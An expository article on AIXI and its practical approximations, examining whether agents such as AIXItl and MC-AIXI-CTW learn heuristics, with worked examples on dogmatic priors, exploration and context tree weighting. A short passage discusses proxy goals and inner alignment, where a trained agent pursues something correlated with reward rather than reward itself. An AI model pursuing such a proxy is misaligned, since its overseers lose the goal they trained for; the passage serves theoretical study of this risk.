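# Do practical approximations of AIXI learn heuristics and shortcuts?

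## AIXI, its approximations and three kinds of shortcut

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, which starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings and collects as much reward from them as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. He combined Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction from the 1960s, which considers every hypothesis a computer could express and gives simpler ones more weight, with Richard Bellman's decision theory from the 1950s, which chooses actions by working through their possible consequences. AIXI still serves as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, places "universal AI", the theory around AIXI, at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence.

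No computer can run AIXI, so every practical approximation replaces some part of it with something easier to compute, such as a smaller set of hypotheses or a search that samples a few futures. Results proved about AIXI apply to an approximation only to the extent that these replacements behave like the original parts. It therefore matters whether approximations learn heuristics and shortcuts in place of the full calculation, and whether further learning corrects any that they learn.

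### Agent, environment and return

AIXI belongs to general reinforcement learning, a setting in which an agent and an environment take turns. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that theorists usually scale to between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward for any history and next action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for any history. Both rules can be complex, and an environment's output can depend on something the agent did a million steps earlier.

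An agent has a box with two buttons. The blue button always gives a reward of 0.4. The red button is either live or dead. A live button gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, while a dead one always gives 0. The agent observes only its rewards. The live box and the dead box are two environments, and "press red until it gives 0, then press blue forever" is a policy.

To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the discounted return

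$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps from now and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the return between 0 and 1, so an agent that presses blue for ever has a return of 0.4 whatever the discount. Discounting also limits how far ahead an agent has to look. With $\gamma = 0.9$, all the rewards from the forty-fifth onwards together contribute at most 0.01.

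Rewards can be random, so an agent can only maximise its expected return. The value $V^\pi_\nu(h)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h$. The Q-value $Q^\pi_\nu(h,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and then follows $\pi$. A star in place of $\pi$ denotes the best possible policy. In the live box with $\gamma = 0.9$, always pressing red has value 0.9, while pressing blue once and then always red has value $0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.85$. In the dead box, always pressing blue has value 0.4, and wasting the first press on red lowers this to 0.36. An agent that knew which box it had would only need to compare these values to choose a button.

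### Every computable hypothesis, weighted by simplicity

The agent does not know which box it has, and outside toy examples it does not have a list of candidates either. Solomonoff's proposal was to put every computer program on the list. Fix a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it coin flips as input. A particular program of $\ell$ bits then comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The universal prior of a string of data $x$ is the total probability of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

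$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Making a program ten bits longer divides its weight by 1,024, so short programs dominate the sum. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) contrasts a string of one million ones, which a very short program can print, with a random string, which has no description shorter than a list of its bits. The length of the shortest program for an object is its Kolmogorov complexity, $K$.

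An agent needs the same idea for environments, which respond to actions. Write $e$ for an observation together with its reward. The mixture environment $\xi$ is the weighted average of all environments $\nu$ in the agent's class $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

The double bar means "given these actions". For AIXI the class contains every computable environment, and the weight $w(\nu)$ is $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

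Suppose now that the class holds only the two boxes and that the program for the dead box is one bit shorter. It gets twice the weight, so the agent starts with 2/3 on dead and 1/3 on live. Under the mixture, red pays with probability $1/3 \times 0.9 = 0.3$. The agent presses red and gets nothing. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that its hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales:

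$$w(\text{live}\mid\text{no pay}) = \frac{1/3 \times 0.1}{1/3 \times 0.1 + 2/3 \times 1} = \frac{1}{21}.$$

A second failure would lower the weight to 1/201, but a single payment would raise it to 1, because a payment has probability zero if the box is dead.

AIXI learns only by changing the weights on its hypotheses. The live and dead hypotheses themselves stay the same, so the live one still predicts payment with probability 0.9 after the press.

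With enough data, that suffices for good prediction. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) adapts a proof by Hutter that bounds the squared error of the mixture's predictions. The expected squared error, summed over all time, is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, where $\mu$ is the true environment. If the shortest program for the environment is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 693 even over an infinite life, so the expected errors must tend to zero. The bound requires the true environment to have positive weight in the prior, a condition called "grain of truth". It covers predictions only for the actions the agent takes.

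### The AIXI equation

AIXI takes the action with the highest expected return under the universal mixture. In compact form it is the policy $\pi^*_\xi(h) = \arg\max_a Q^*_\xi(h,a)$. Written out in full, with a fixed horizon in place of discounting, the action at time $t$ is

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

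The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that stands for a possible world: given the agent's actions, it outputs observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The last sum adds up the weights of the programs that reproduce the whole history so far and also produce one particular future. A program that gets any part of the past wrong drops out of the sum, which is why Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes AIXI as learning by elimination. The programs are deterministic, and a noisy environment such as the live box is represented as a mixture of them, so eliminating programs is equivalent to reweighting probabilistic hypotheses.

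The square bracket holds the total reward in that future, up to the horizon $m$ steps ahead. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum averages over what the environment might send back, and each max takes the value of the best action the agent could then choose, given what it has seen. The $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the action itself instead of its value. This alternation is called expectimax. It resembles the minimax calculation in a chess program, with chance in place of the opponent.

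The box shows the effect of the alternation. If the agent looks one press ahead, red is worth 0.3 and blue 0.4, so it chooses blue. If it looks two presses ahead, opening with blue teaches it nothing, so it would press blue again for a total of 0.8. Opening with red is worth 0.3 for the first press. With probability 0.3 the button pays, the agent knows the box is live, and a second press of red is worth 0.9. With probability 0.7 it fails, and the agent switches to blue for 0.4. The total is $0.3 + 0.3\times 0.9 + 0.7\times 0.4 = 0.85$, so the agent chooses red. It needs no separate rule telling it to explore, because the calculation includes what it would learn from trying the doubtful button.

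### Why exact AIXI needs no heuristics

People use rules of thumb in chess because the full game tree is too large to search. AIXI, by definition, evaluates every computable hypothesis and every sequence of actions up to its horizon, so it doesn't need rules of thumb to save computation.

AIXI also doesn't keep the results of its planning. It stores the complete history, and after each new observation it plans the rest of its life from scratch. It is a policy in the mathematical sense, since its equation assigns an action to every history, but it has no table or network that stores a policy and changes with practice. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) call such pure planning wasteful because each step discards the previous step's computation. They describe policy learning as a way to store that computation in parameters for later use.

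In most practical reinforcement learning, a reward adjusts the agent's parameters so that the actions before it become more likely. AIXI instead treats a reward as evidence, which can make the rewarded action less likely. Suppose the example also includes a hypothesis that the red button gives a reward exactly once. A reward from red raises the weight of that hypothesis, and if the weight rises far enough, AIXI switches to blue immediately.

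The programs in AIXI's mixture only predict, and an expectimax search picks the action. Even a clever program that describes a world full of creatures with habits therefore cannot give AIXI a habit. In one online discussion, a participant complained that AIXI only memorises its inputs, has no division between training and use, and reinforces no behaviour. Another reader replied that many of the programs inside it presumably do reinforce behaviour, though the formalism doesn't show it. He then withdrew the point because he had been imagining that the programs controlled AIXI's actions.

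AIXI's goal is fixed, like its search. Its equation specifies reward as the quantity to maximize, so exact AIXI does not acquire a different goal as it learns. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the aixi perspective on ai safety* considers this AIXI's main weakness for alignment research, because a model that assumes its utility function from the outset cannot address "inner alignment", the question of which goals a trained system ends up with. The objection is fair, but it concerns the theory's scope, since studying how goals arise in training requires looking at agents that AIXI does not describe.

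AIXI does not need heuristics, but it may still act poorly. The choice of universal machine $U$ affects which programs are short, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the earlier result that AIXI may never act optimally if its universal prior is bad.

### What an approximation has to replace

AIXI is incomputable. Calculating its weights requires knowing which programs reproduce the history, but some programs run forever without producing the next output. No general procedure can identify all the programs that do this, since that would solve the halting problem.

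An incomputable quantity may still be limit computable, which means that some program produces a stream of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has. Hutter described AIXI with a finite lifetime as limit computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) then proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the standard infinite-horizon form is not. One difficulty is that when two actions have exactly equal value, either will do, but establishing that they are equal can take forever. An agent that accepts any action within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this problem, and with a suitable definition of value Leike and Hutter obtain a limit-computable version. This version can be approached in principle, but the result does not provide a program that finishes on time.

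Search would be infeasible even if prediction took no computation. The computation required by plain expectimax grows as the number of possible combinations of action, observation and reward, raised to the power of the horizon. The two-button box has two actions and three possible rewards, so a search that allows every pairing has about $2\times 10^{23}$ branches at thirty steps.

Veness and colleagues divide AIXI into learning and planning and conclude that both need approximating. Learning has two computationally demanding parts, the class of hypotheses and the inference that weighs them, so together with the search used in planning there are three things to replace. AIXItl, for example, restricts the length and running time of its programs, while MC-AIXI-CTW predicts with context trees and searches by sampling. Some later designs drop a part. Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour and improves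 on it by one step instead of planning, and AIQI predicts its returns directly, without a world model.

### Three kinds of shortcut

A heuristic is a rule that takes little computation and stands in for full inference or full search. It can be accurate or inaccurate. For an agent that knows its box is live, for example, "always press red" takes almost no computation to follow and is exactly optimal. "Shortcut" is a more specific term, and it is used for three different phenomena.

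A search shortcut is a stored or predicted action or value that an agent uses in place of planning. A commuter who takes the 8.10 train every morning without looking at the timetable is using one. The habit may well have come from earlier planning, and on most days it leads to the same choice as planning again would.

A prediction shortcut is a cue or simplified model that predicts well on the histories seen so far but fails on others. For example, someone notices that the corner shop is open whenever its window is bright, and from then on judges by the window. This works until the owner leaves the lights on overnight. The person then wrongly believes the shop is open, but their plan to walk over and buy milk may be sound given that belief.

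A proxy goal is something that went with reward in training and that the agent now pursues instead of reward. A miser, for example, began saving money to live comfortably but now saves for its own sake and lives in discomfort. He need not have any false beliefs, and he may plan carefully. *Reward is not the optimization target* describes a test that distinguishes an agent with a proxy goal from one that seeks reward. In the test, an agent that earned its reward in training by eating pizza must choose between reward without pizza and pizza without reward. The essay calls an agent that reliably takes the reward a "reward optimizer", while one that reliably takes the pizza has some other goal.

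The three kinds of shortcut can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the box has a lamp that shines during training whenever the red button pays. An agent that presses red when the lamp is on might have a search shortcut, in which it has stored pressing red as its response to the lamp. It might have a prediction shortcut, in which it uses the lamp to predict payment. Or it might have a proxy goal, in which it wants the lamp to shine and presses red because the two seemed to go together in training. Telling these apart requires changing the box. If the lamp is disconnected from the payments, an agent with the prediction shortcut expects money that does not come. If the agent knows the new payments, one with a search shortcut may still press red even though its own model now predicts more reward from blue. If a third button turns on the lamp and pays nothing, only an agent with the proxy goal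 presses it while correctly predicting zero reward.

### Built in or learned, passing or permanent

Approximations of AIXI trivially use heuristics, because every part that a designer simplifies to reduce computation is one. A programmer who caps the horizon at ten steps, or limits the model to the last few observations, has built in a heuristic before the agent receives any data. Designs differ in whether the agent also learns heuristics. Catt and colleagues class MC-AIXI-CTW with AIXI as an agent that plans without learning a policy. MuZero, a game-playing program that combines planning with learning, trains its policy to predict the good actions that its search finds, so it learns search shortcuts by design.

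A shortcut can come partly from the agent's design and partly from its experience. The designer sets the memory limit, but which cue the agent relies on within that limit depends on its experience. If the true cause of a reward lies further back than the model's memory reaches, Bayes' rule will still favour whichever recent signal predicts the reward best, so the agent learns a prediction shortcut within the built-in limit.

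More experience corrects some of these faults but not others. If the agent's hypothesis class contains the true environment, the error bound guarantees that weight shifts towards hypotheses that predict what the agent actually sees, so a misleading cue loses weight once it has led to enough wrong predictions. If the class contains nothing close to the true environment, there is no such guarantee, and more data tends to make the agent more certain of the least bad hypothesis it has.

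Even a perfect hypothesis class does not help an agent that never collects the relevant data. In the two-button example with a live box, an agent whose designer let it look only one press ahead compares expected payments of 0.3 and 0.4 and presses blue. Both hypotheses predicted that payment equally well, so the weights stay at 1/3 and 2/3 and the agent makes the same choice again. It keeps pressing blue for 0.4 forever, although the other button is worth 0.9.

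Full planning does better but does not remove the risk. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent values an opening press of red at 0.525 and pressing blue throughout at 0.4, so it tries red. If the red button is live, that press still fails one time in ten. After a failure, the weight on "live" falls to 1/21 and another try is worth only 0.384, so the agent presses blue from then on. It has used no heuristic. Giving up was the correct decision given its prior and its discount, but it means the agent will never see the evidence that would change that decision.

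## How exact and time-limited AIXI can follow fixed rules

An agent with a perfect planner can still behave as if it followed a rule of thumb. In the two-button box, a full planner abandoned a live red button for good after one unlucky press, but an agent can also follow a fixed rule without any bad luck. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any computable policy, however bad, some choice of universal machine makes AIXI follow it. AIXI does so as long as the policy's expected value stays above a threshold, which can be set as low as one likes. A computable policy is one that a program can carry out, so the result covers every rule of thumb that can be stated precisely.

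The choice of universal machine hardly matters for pure prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine changes the bound on prediction errors only by a constant. AIXI has no such guarantee because its prior influences which actions it takes, and it sees only the results of those actions, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

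### A prior that makes any habit optimal

The proof starts from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and a policy $\pi$, such as "always press blue". Leike and Hutter then define an environment $\nu$ that produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as $\xi$ as long as every action agrees with $\pi$. After the first action that disagrees with $\pi$, $\nu$ gives zero reward forever, which they call going to hell.

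This environment belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class, so a universal prior may give it a large weight, provided that every other environment keeps some weight too. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. (The weights may sum to less than 1.) Leike and Hutter call the prior behind $\xi'$ dogmatic.

Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far. Its weight on $\nu$ is then $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, and its weight on the ordinary mixture is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If it goes on following $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict the same value, $V^\pi_\xi(h)$. If it takes any other action $a$, $\nu$ predicts zero and $\xi$ can predict at most 1. Therefore

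$$Q^*_{\xi'}(h,a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 \;<\; \varepsilon.$$

Whenever $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, the action that $\pi$ recommends is the only optimal one.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 1/9$, so that $\nu$ has a weight of 0.9, and the blue button gives a reward of 0.2 at every press. The agent has never pressed red. It assigns probability 0.9 to red leading to zero reward forever, and the best possible outcome in the remaining 0.1 is a reward of 1 forever. Red is therefore worth at most 0.1 and blue is worth 0.2, so the agent presses blue. If red actually gives a reward of 1 nine times out of ten, the agent loses 0.7 per press on average by always pressing blue.

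Making the agent more patient would not help. A patient agent usually explores more because it has longer to benefit from what it finds, but the return always lies between 0 and 1, so the ceiling of 0.1 on red holds for every discount factor. The agent might try red only if blue gave a lower reward, such as 0.05, because it would then lose little by switching.

### Why experience leaves the belief alone

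Suppose the agent has pressed blue a thousand times, and let $p$ be the probability that $\xi$ gave to that history. By construction $\nu$ gave it the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the new weight on $\nu$ is

$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,p} = 0.9.$$

A million presses would give the same answer.

This is consistent with the error bound in the previous section, which covers only the actions the agent takes. Leike and Hutter recall a theorem of Hutter's that has the same limitation for values. While AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, but its estimates for other actions need not. One press of red followed by any positive reward would immediately cut the weight of $\nu$ to zero, because $\nu$ assigns such a reward zero probability.

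At every step, AIXI evaluates the plan "press red once and see", including the value of what it would learn, and rejects it because it assigns a 90% chance to losing everything. An observer who watched only the button presses would see a simple rule. The habit comes from the prior AIXI started with, not from anything it learned or from a flaw in its search.

### How much depends on the machine

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do badly even on some very easy tasks. For example, an agent might earn 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If AIXI's prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right, it earns a third of the available reward, which is less than it would earn by tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI does learn to predict the sequence if it cares only about the next reward. On the bits that the policy gets wrong, such an agent expects no reward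 from following the policy, so the prospect of hell doesn't deter it from deviating.

The result is stronger for agents with a finite lifetime: every policy, computable or not, is the only optimal one under some universal mixture. Agents therefore cannot be ranked under the theory until a universal machine is chosen. Legg–Hutter intelligence scores an agent by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by their prior. AIXI gets the highest score when it uses the same machine as the measure. When the machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, and the score of an agent that does nothing can be arbitrarily close to the highest.

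A second construction in the same paper gives every policy the same value, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. For an agent with two actions and a lifetime of $m$ steps, the machine uses the first $m$ bits of each program as a scrambling key and flips the agent's action wherever the key has a 1. All keys have equal weight, so the scrambled actions have the same probabilities whatever the agent does.

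Leike and Hutter regard both machines as unnatural. The scrambling machine clearly is, because it has no program of $m$ bits or fewer and has to be rebuilt for each lifetime. The dogmatic machine is harder to rule out. One proposal is to accept only machines that can translate to and from a reference machine with short programs, but the dogmatic machine could pass this test. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the one in the example needs about four extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. Translation in the other direction needs little more than a description of the habit, which is short if the habit is simple. The proposal also leaves open which reference machine to use. Markus Müller had earlier tried to single out natural machines mathematically, but he proved that his method has no solution.

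The theorem shows that some universal machines make AIXI dogmatic, but not that a machine based on an ordinary programming language would make it dogmatic about anything in particular. For practical approximations, the way a prior produces dogmatism matters more than the choice of machine, because Leike and Hutter's argument applies to Bayesian reinforcement learners in general, as long as the designer can reweight the prior freely. They name one notable exception, the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, for agents whose horizon grows without limit. In these environments the agent sees the full state and can always return to any state it has left, so no hypothesis in the class describes a hell.

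### A demonstration in a gridworld

In *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis supervised by Leike and Hutter, Aslanides (2016) built small versions of AIXI and its relatives that run in a web browser. Most experiments use a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent starts in a corner, each step gives a reward of −1, and one square holds a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. The agent uses Bayes' rule to weigh a list of candidate mazes and plans with a sampled search that typically looks six steps ahead.

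Aslanides gave the agent a dogmatic prior under which the squares next to its corner were probably traps. A trap would carry a penalty of 5 per step forever, compared with 1 per step for waiting in the corner. The maze contained no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole simulation and never received a positive reward.

This example illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, since the designer chose the prior to produce the result. The thesis describes the trap probability only as high but less than 1, so readers cannot calculate how much lower it could have been without the agent moving. The example does show that the effect also occurs in an agent that a computer can run, with a short list of hypotheses and an approximate search.

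The thesis also describes an agent that gets stuck for a different reason. The MDL ("minimum description length") agent acts only on the simplest hypothesis that the evidence has not strictly ruled out. In the maze, it walked to the first square on its list and waited there for the dispenser to give a reward. After four steps without one, the chance that a working dispenser would have given no reward was already below 0.4%, but that chance never reaches zero, so the agent stayed until the end of the run. The Bayesian agent in the corner lacks the evidence that would change its beliefs, whereas the MDL agent has the evidence but its simplified form of inference fails to use it.

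### Exploration as a remedy and what it costs

The usual response to dogmatic priors is to make the agent explore more than it calculates is best, using a method such as Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights, and acts as if that environment were the true one. After one effective horizon, the number of steps beyond which discounting makes further rewards negligible, it draws again using the updated weights.

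*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that, for any countable class of environments that contains the true one, the expected gap between the value of the Thompson sampling agent's policy and the best possible value tends to zero over time. Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI lacks this property in the class of all computable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, also lists BayesExp, which adds phases of exploration to the Bayesian agent, as achieving a form of asymptotic optimality.

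In the example, suppose for simplicity that the remaining weight of 0.1 is all on the hypothesis that red gives a reward of 1 every time. Each draw then has a 10% chance of making the agent press red. The chance that it still hasn't tried red is 35% after ten draws and about 0.5% after fifty. If red gives that reward, the first press disproves the dogma and the agent's reward rises from 0.2 to 1.

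The calculation changes if the agent's beliefs are reasonable, for example because nine out of ten such boxes really do shut down when someone presses red. Thompson sampling will still try red sooner or later, even though red is a bad bet by the agent's own estimate. Averaged over many boxes, its long-run income is $0.1\times 1 + 0.9\times 0 = 0.1$ per press, half of what the cautious agent earns by staying with blue.

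Asymptotic optimality does not measure this loss, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its present position. An agent in hell counts as optimal because the best value it can still get is zero. Leike and Hutter make this complaint about the weak form of the criterion, which BayesExp satisfies, and add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. Regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy from the beginning, is a stricter measure. The Thompson sampling paper proves that regret grows more slowly than time, but only if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. No agent can guarantee such slow growth in environments with traps.

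Exploration can also be slow where nothing is dangerous. Aslanides ran Thompson sampling in the ordinary maze, and it did clearly worse than the Bayesian agent, never finding the dispenser within the first fifty steps in any of fifty runs. The agent sampled a square as the dispenser's location and acted on that guess for ten to fifteen steps, although four steps on the square would have been enough to check it. Shorter commitments would have wasted less time, but the agent used the same number for its planning horizon, and a shorter horizon would have prevented it from planning a route to distant squares. The Thompson sampling agent still beat a standard learner that explored by random moves.

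One unexplained result is a reason for caution about these simulations. In one comparison, agents that sought unpredictable observations and ignored reward earned more reward than the Bayesian agent. Aslanides considered whether a bug in the planner was the cause but thought it unlikely.

### AIXItl and the search for provably good programs

Exact AIXI has unlimited computing time, so it follows a fixed rule only if its beliefs lead it to. An agent with a deadline may also follow one because it can't compute anything better in time. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, is named for its limits on computing time per step ($t$) and program length ($l$).

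One way to bound AIXI is to admit only short, fast environments into the mixture and keep the exhaustive search unchanged. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows that the resulting agent needs $2^l$ times the computation of a brute-force planner that already knows the environment. In chess, that planner is a minimax search with no shortcuts, and it plays very poorly in any reasonable time.

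Hutter therefore bounds the policies instead. AIXItl considers every short, fast program that chooses actions, whatever method it uses, and lets the most promising one act. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) calls this a "best vote" and contrasts it with a weighted majority.

To make the programs comparable, Hutter requires each one to output two things at every step: an action and a number $w$, its claim about how much reward it will collect from then on. A bad program could claim any figure it liked, so AIXItl accepts a program $p$ only with a proof that it never overrates itself:

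$$w^p(h) \le V^p_\xi(h) \quad\text{for every history } h.$$

The value on the right is incomputable, but a program can still compute a lower bound on it to use on the left. If rewards are never negative, the value is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each program that might be the agent's world. The sum of only some of these terms cannot exceed the full value, and with more computing time, the program can include more terms.

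The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Before the agent's first action, generate every binary string of length $l_P$ and check whether it is a proof, in a fixed formal logic, that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put a timer on each program that remains. If it produces no output within $t$ computing steps, stop it, set its claim to zero and give it an arbitrary action.
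4. At each step of the agent's life, run all these programs on the history so far, take the action of the program with the highest claim, and record what happens.

The set-up takes time of order $l_P^2\, 2^{l_P}$, and each later step takes time of order $2^l\, t$. A bound of $l = 100$ bits allows programs only about as long as a dozen characters of text, but AIXItl would have to run up to $10^{30}$ of them at every step. The set-up takes far more time, because proofs are typically much longer than the programs they concern. Hutter called AIXItl computationally intractable in his survey of the field's first decade. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, an early short account, suggests finding the programs and proofs by heuristic search, genetic algorithms or theorem provers. A practical AIXItl would therefore need heuristics even to find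 its candidate programs.

### The winning program can be a heuristic

The two-button box with two presses left is a small example. Blue gives a reward of 0.4, the agent puts weight 1/3 on a live red button, and values refer to this two-hypothesis mixture. One candidate program always presses blue. It can claim a value of 0.8, which is trivial to prove because blue gives 0.4 in both boxes. A second candidate plans ahead. If it finishes in time, it calculates that opening with red is worth 0.85 and claims this higher value, so AIXItl presses red. If the timer stops it, its claim is zero, so AIXItl presses blue, following a rule that ignores the history because that rule's value is easy to prove.

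A third candidate could store the results of planning as a fixed rule: "press red; if that gives a reward, press red again, otherwise press blue". It stores both the actions and the claim 0.85, so it needs almost no computing time when the agent acts, but it needs a longer proof. If $l_P$ is large enough for that proof, AIXItl chooses this program even when the planner runs out of time. The stored rule is a search shortcut that is exactly optimal in this box, and the proof search during set-up replaces planning at each step.

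AIXItl does not use a good heuristic if its value can't be proved within the bounds on length, time and proof. Hutter proved that no program within those bounds ever claims a higher expected reward than AIXItl does, but his theorem does not cover the reward actually earned. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* acknowledges that some programs may choose good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them. Hutter doubts that a program beyond a certain complexity could find good actions without some way of justifying them, but he grants that the justification might not translate into an estimate of expected reward. A program that chooses good actions could therefore have a provable claim of zero.

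AIXItl fixes its set of candidate programs before it receives any reward. Later rewards enter the history, the programs recalculate their claims, and a different program may take control at any step. High past reward doesn't help a program get selected unless it raises that program's claim. AIXItl therefore selects heuristics by proof, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner strengthens whatever behavior came before a reward.

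A candidate program could still learn from reward. Each program keeps its working memory from one step to the next, so the winner might itself be a learning algorithm that forms habits. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests that analyzing the winning programs might reveal familiar AI methods, but calls this "pure speculation".

### Telling belief from limited computation

An agent that always presses blue may do so because it believes red is fatal or because it did not have time to calculate red's value. Two interventions distinguish these causes.

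One remedy is to give the agent more computing power. Hutter's early account states that AIXItl's behaviour converges to AIXI's as the bounds on time and length grow. In the miniature, a longer time limit lets the planner finish, and AIXItl switches to red. Extra time changes nothing if the cause is a dogmatic prior. AIXItl checks every claimed value against the value under its own mixture, so with the dogmatic prior of the earlier example, no program that opens with red can validly claim more than 0.1. The proof requirement that excludes programs that overstate their value therefore also excludes the program that would discover the truth.

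The other intervention is to supply the missing evidence by making the agent press red once. If red gives a reward, the dogmatic agent immediately drops its belief and plans without it from then on. An agent that is short of time may go back to blue, because a program that can use this evidence must still finish within the time limit. A practical agent with both a dogmatic prior and too little time may keep pressing blue after either intervention alone.

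## World models learned from short contexts

MC-AIXI-CTW, built by Veness and colleagues, runs on an ordinary workstation because its hypotheses are much simpler than the programs in AIXI's mixture. Each hypothesis predicts the next bit of the history from a limited number of immediately preceding bits, called the context. The agent weighs every such hypothesis exactly, so it does full Bayesian inference within that class. Any shortcuts in its predictions therefore come from the limits of the class or from a lack of data.

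### Prediction suffix trees

The agent writes each action, observation and reward as a fixed number of bits. Each hypothesis is a prediction suffix tree, a small decision tree for reading the history backwards. The agent starts at the root, takes one branch if the latest bit was 1 and the other if it was 0, and continues with the bit before that until it reaches a leaf. The leaf holds the probability that the next bit will be 1. In an example from Veness and colleagues, every history that ends in a 1 followed by a 0 leads to a leaf with probability 0.3.

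The agent has to learn the leaf probabilities by counting. If a leaf's context has preceded $a$ zeros and $b$ ones so far, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimate is

$$\Pr(\text{next bit}=1) = \frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

A new leaf's estimated probability that the next bit is 1 starts at 1/2, rises to 3/4 after a single 1, and is about 0.95 after ten 1s in a row. It never reaches 0 or 1, so the model never treats either bit as impossible.

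The agent adds the bits of its own actions to the history, where they serve as context for later bits. It does not try to predict its actions, and adding their bits leaves the counts unchanged.

### Weighing all the trees at once

If contexts can be at most one bit long, only two trees are possible. One is a single leaf that ignores the context, and the other has separate leaves for "the last bit was 0" and "the last bit was 1". The history starts with a 0, which serves only as context, followed by the bits 1, 0, 1, 0.

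The single leaf updates its estimate after every bit and gives the sequence a probability of

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac38=\tfrac{3}{128}.$$

In the other tree, the leaf for a previous 0 counts two 1s, and the leaf for a previous 1 counts two 0s. Each leaf gives its own bits a probability of $\tfrac12\times\tfrac34=\tfrac38$, so the tree gives the sequence a probability of 9/64, six times what the single leaf gives it. With equal prior weights, the tree that uses the previous bit now has 6/7 of the posterior, so after four bits the agent relies mostly on the rule that bits alternate. This tree gives a probability of 5/6 that the next bit is 1, the single leaf gives 1/2, and the weighted average is 11/14, or about 0.79.

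For deeper trees, the prior weight depends on the length of a code that contains a 1 for every branching point and a 0 for every leaf above the maximum depth. A code of $k$ bits gives a weight of $2^{-k}$, so larger trees start with less weight. The number of trees grows from 5 of depth two or less to 677 of depth four or less and 458,330 of depth five or less. The agents in the experiments use depths from 32 to 96.

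Context tree weighting (CTW), an algorithm that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, avoids listing the trees. It keeps one large tree with a pair of counts at every node $n$ and calculates a weighted probability for each node from the bits $h_n$ that followed its context:

$$P_w^n=\begin{cases}\Pr_{kt}(h_n) & \text{at the maximum depth,}\\[2pt] \tfrac12\Pr_{kt}(h_n)+\tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1} & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

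The first term covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second covers those that branch further. Any subtree on the left can go with any subtree on the right, so a product of two sums covers all the combinations. In the example, the root's value is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac{3}{128}+\tfrac12\times\tfrac{9}{64}=\tfrac{21}{256}$, which is the average over the two trees.

Each new bit changes the counts only along one path from the root to the deepest level. At depth five, updating six nodes therefore replaces separate calculations for 458,330 hypotheses.

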